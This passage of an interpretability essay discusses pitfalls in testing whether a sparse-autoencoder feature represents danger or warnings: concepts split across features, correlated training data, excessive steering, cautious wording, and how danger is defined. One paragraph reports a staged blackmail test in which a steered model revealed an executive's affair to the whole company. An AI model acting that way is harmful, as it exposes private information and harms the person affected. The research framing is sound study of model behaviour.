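The views predict the same results for harmless passages without caveats and for steering in free text, and nearly the same results for dangerous passages that lead to warnings. These are the cases people see when they inspect a feature's activating examples or try it out in a chat. The steps that help distinguish the views are the two mixed cells, the choices, and the ablation. The fictional results would count against the next-token version and the caveat version but would be compatible with the broad continuation version. No result could count against that version unless its defenders said in advance which later text the feature summarises.

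### Ways the test can mislead

**The concept may be split among several features.** Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known values for voice, tense, sentiment and subject, and found that it took at least 10 SAE features to capture a concept well. Suppose the danger feature responds only to kitchen fires, with an activation of 6 on the quarter of dangerous passages that describe them and 0 on the rest. Its danger coefficient would be only 1.5, and a reader might conclude that the model hardly represents danger. Running the regression separately for each kind of danger would show that the feature is specific to fires, and researchers could then test the related features as a group.

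Mueller and colleagues also varied how strongly the concepts were correlated in the data used to train the SAEs and probes. Above a correlation of 0.5, most methods became worse at separating them. Danger and warnings are correlated in the text researchers normally use to train SAEs, so a feature may mix the two even if the model keeps them apart. Balanced test passages can detect this mixing but can't undo it, so a caveat coefficient of 2.0 could come from the SAE rather than the model.

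**Steering can be too strong.** Mueller and colleagues set features to five times their highest normal activation and found that steering one concept often changed unrelated ones. At that strength, a model might choose Plan B because it can no longer make sense of Plan A. Researchers should start within the feature's normal range, increase the strength gradually and watch the control questions. Scoring can also hide the effects of steering. In one of the staged blackmail scenarios that Sofroniew and colleagues used, strongly subtracting the "calm" direction often led the model to reveal an executive's affair to the whole company, which didn't count as blackmail but was at least as harmful.

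**The choice may only reflect cautious wording.** If the prompt calls one plan "the careful route", a feature that makes cautious words more likely could lead the model to choose that plan without representing any danger. Neutral names reduce this risk. A stricter version reverses the names, so that "the Careful Traveller tour" crosses thin ice and "the Daredevil tour" follows the main road. In this version, researchers steer the feature over the whole prompt. The model should favour the Daredevil tour if steering makes it more sensitive to danger, and the Careful Traveller tour if steering only makes cautious words more likely.

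**The designer decides what counts as danger.** Passages about only hot oil and saws test for physical danger. The 150 activities that Zhu and colleagues had their model rate include bungee jumping, betting on horses and plagiarism. A feature could respond to bungee jumping but not to plagiarism, and whether that is a failure depends on what its label means. Several people could rate how likely and how serious the harm in each passage is, and the regression could use their average ratings in place of the yes-or-no factor.

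Researchers could also have a language model write new passages from the feature's activating examples, as Tian and colleagues did, without showing it the label. People who don't know how active the feature was would then rate those passages for danger. If activation follows something other than the rated danger, such as a person's carelessness, the feature may still represent a concept, but the label would be wrong.
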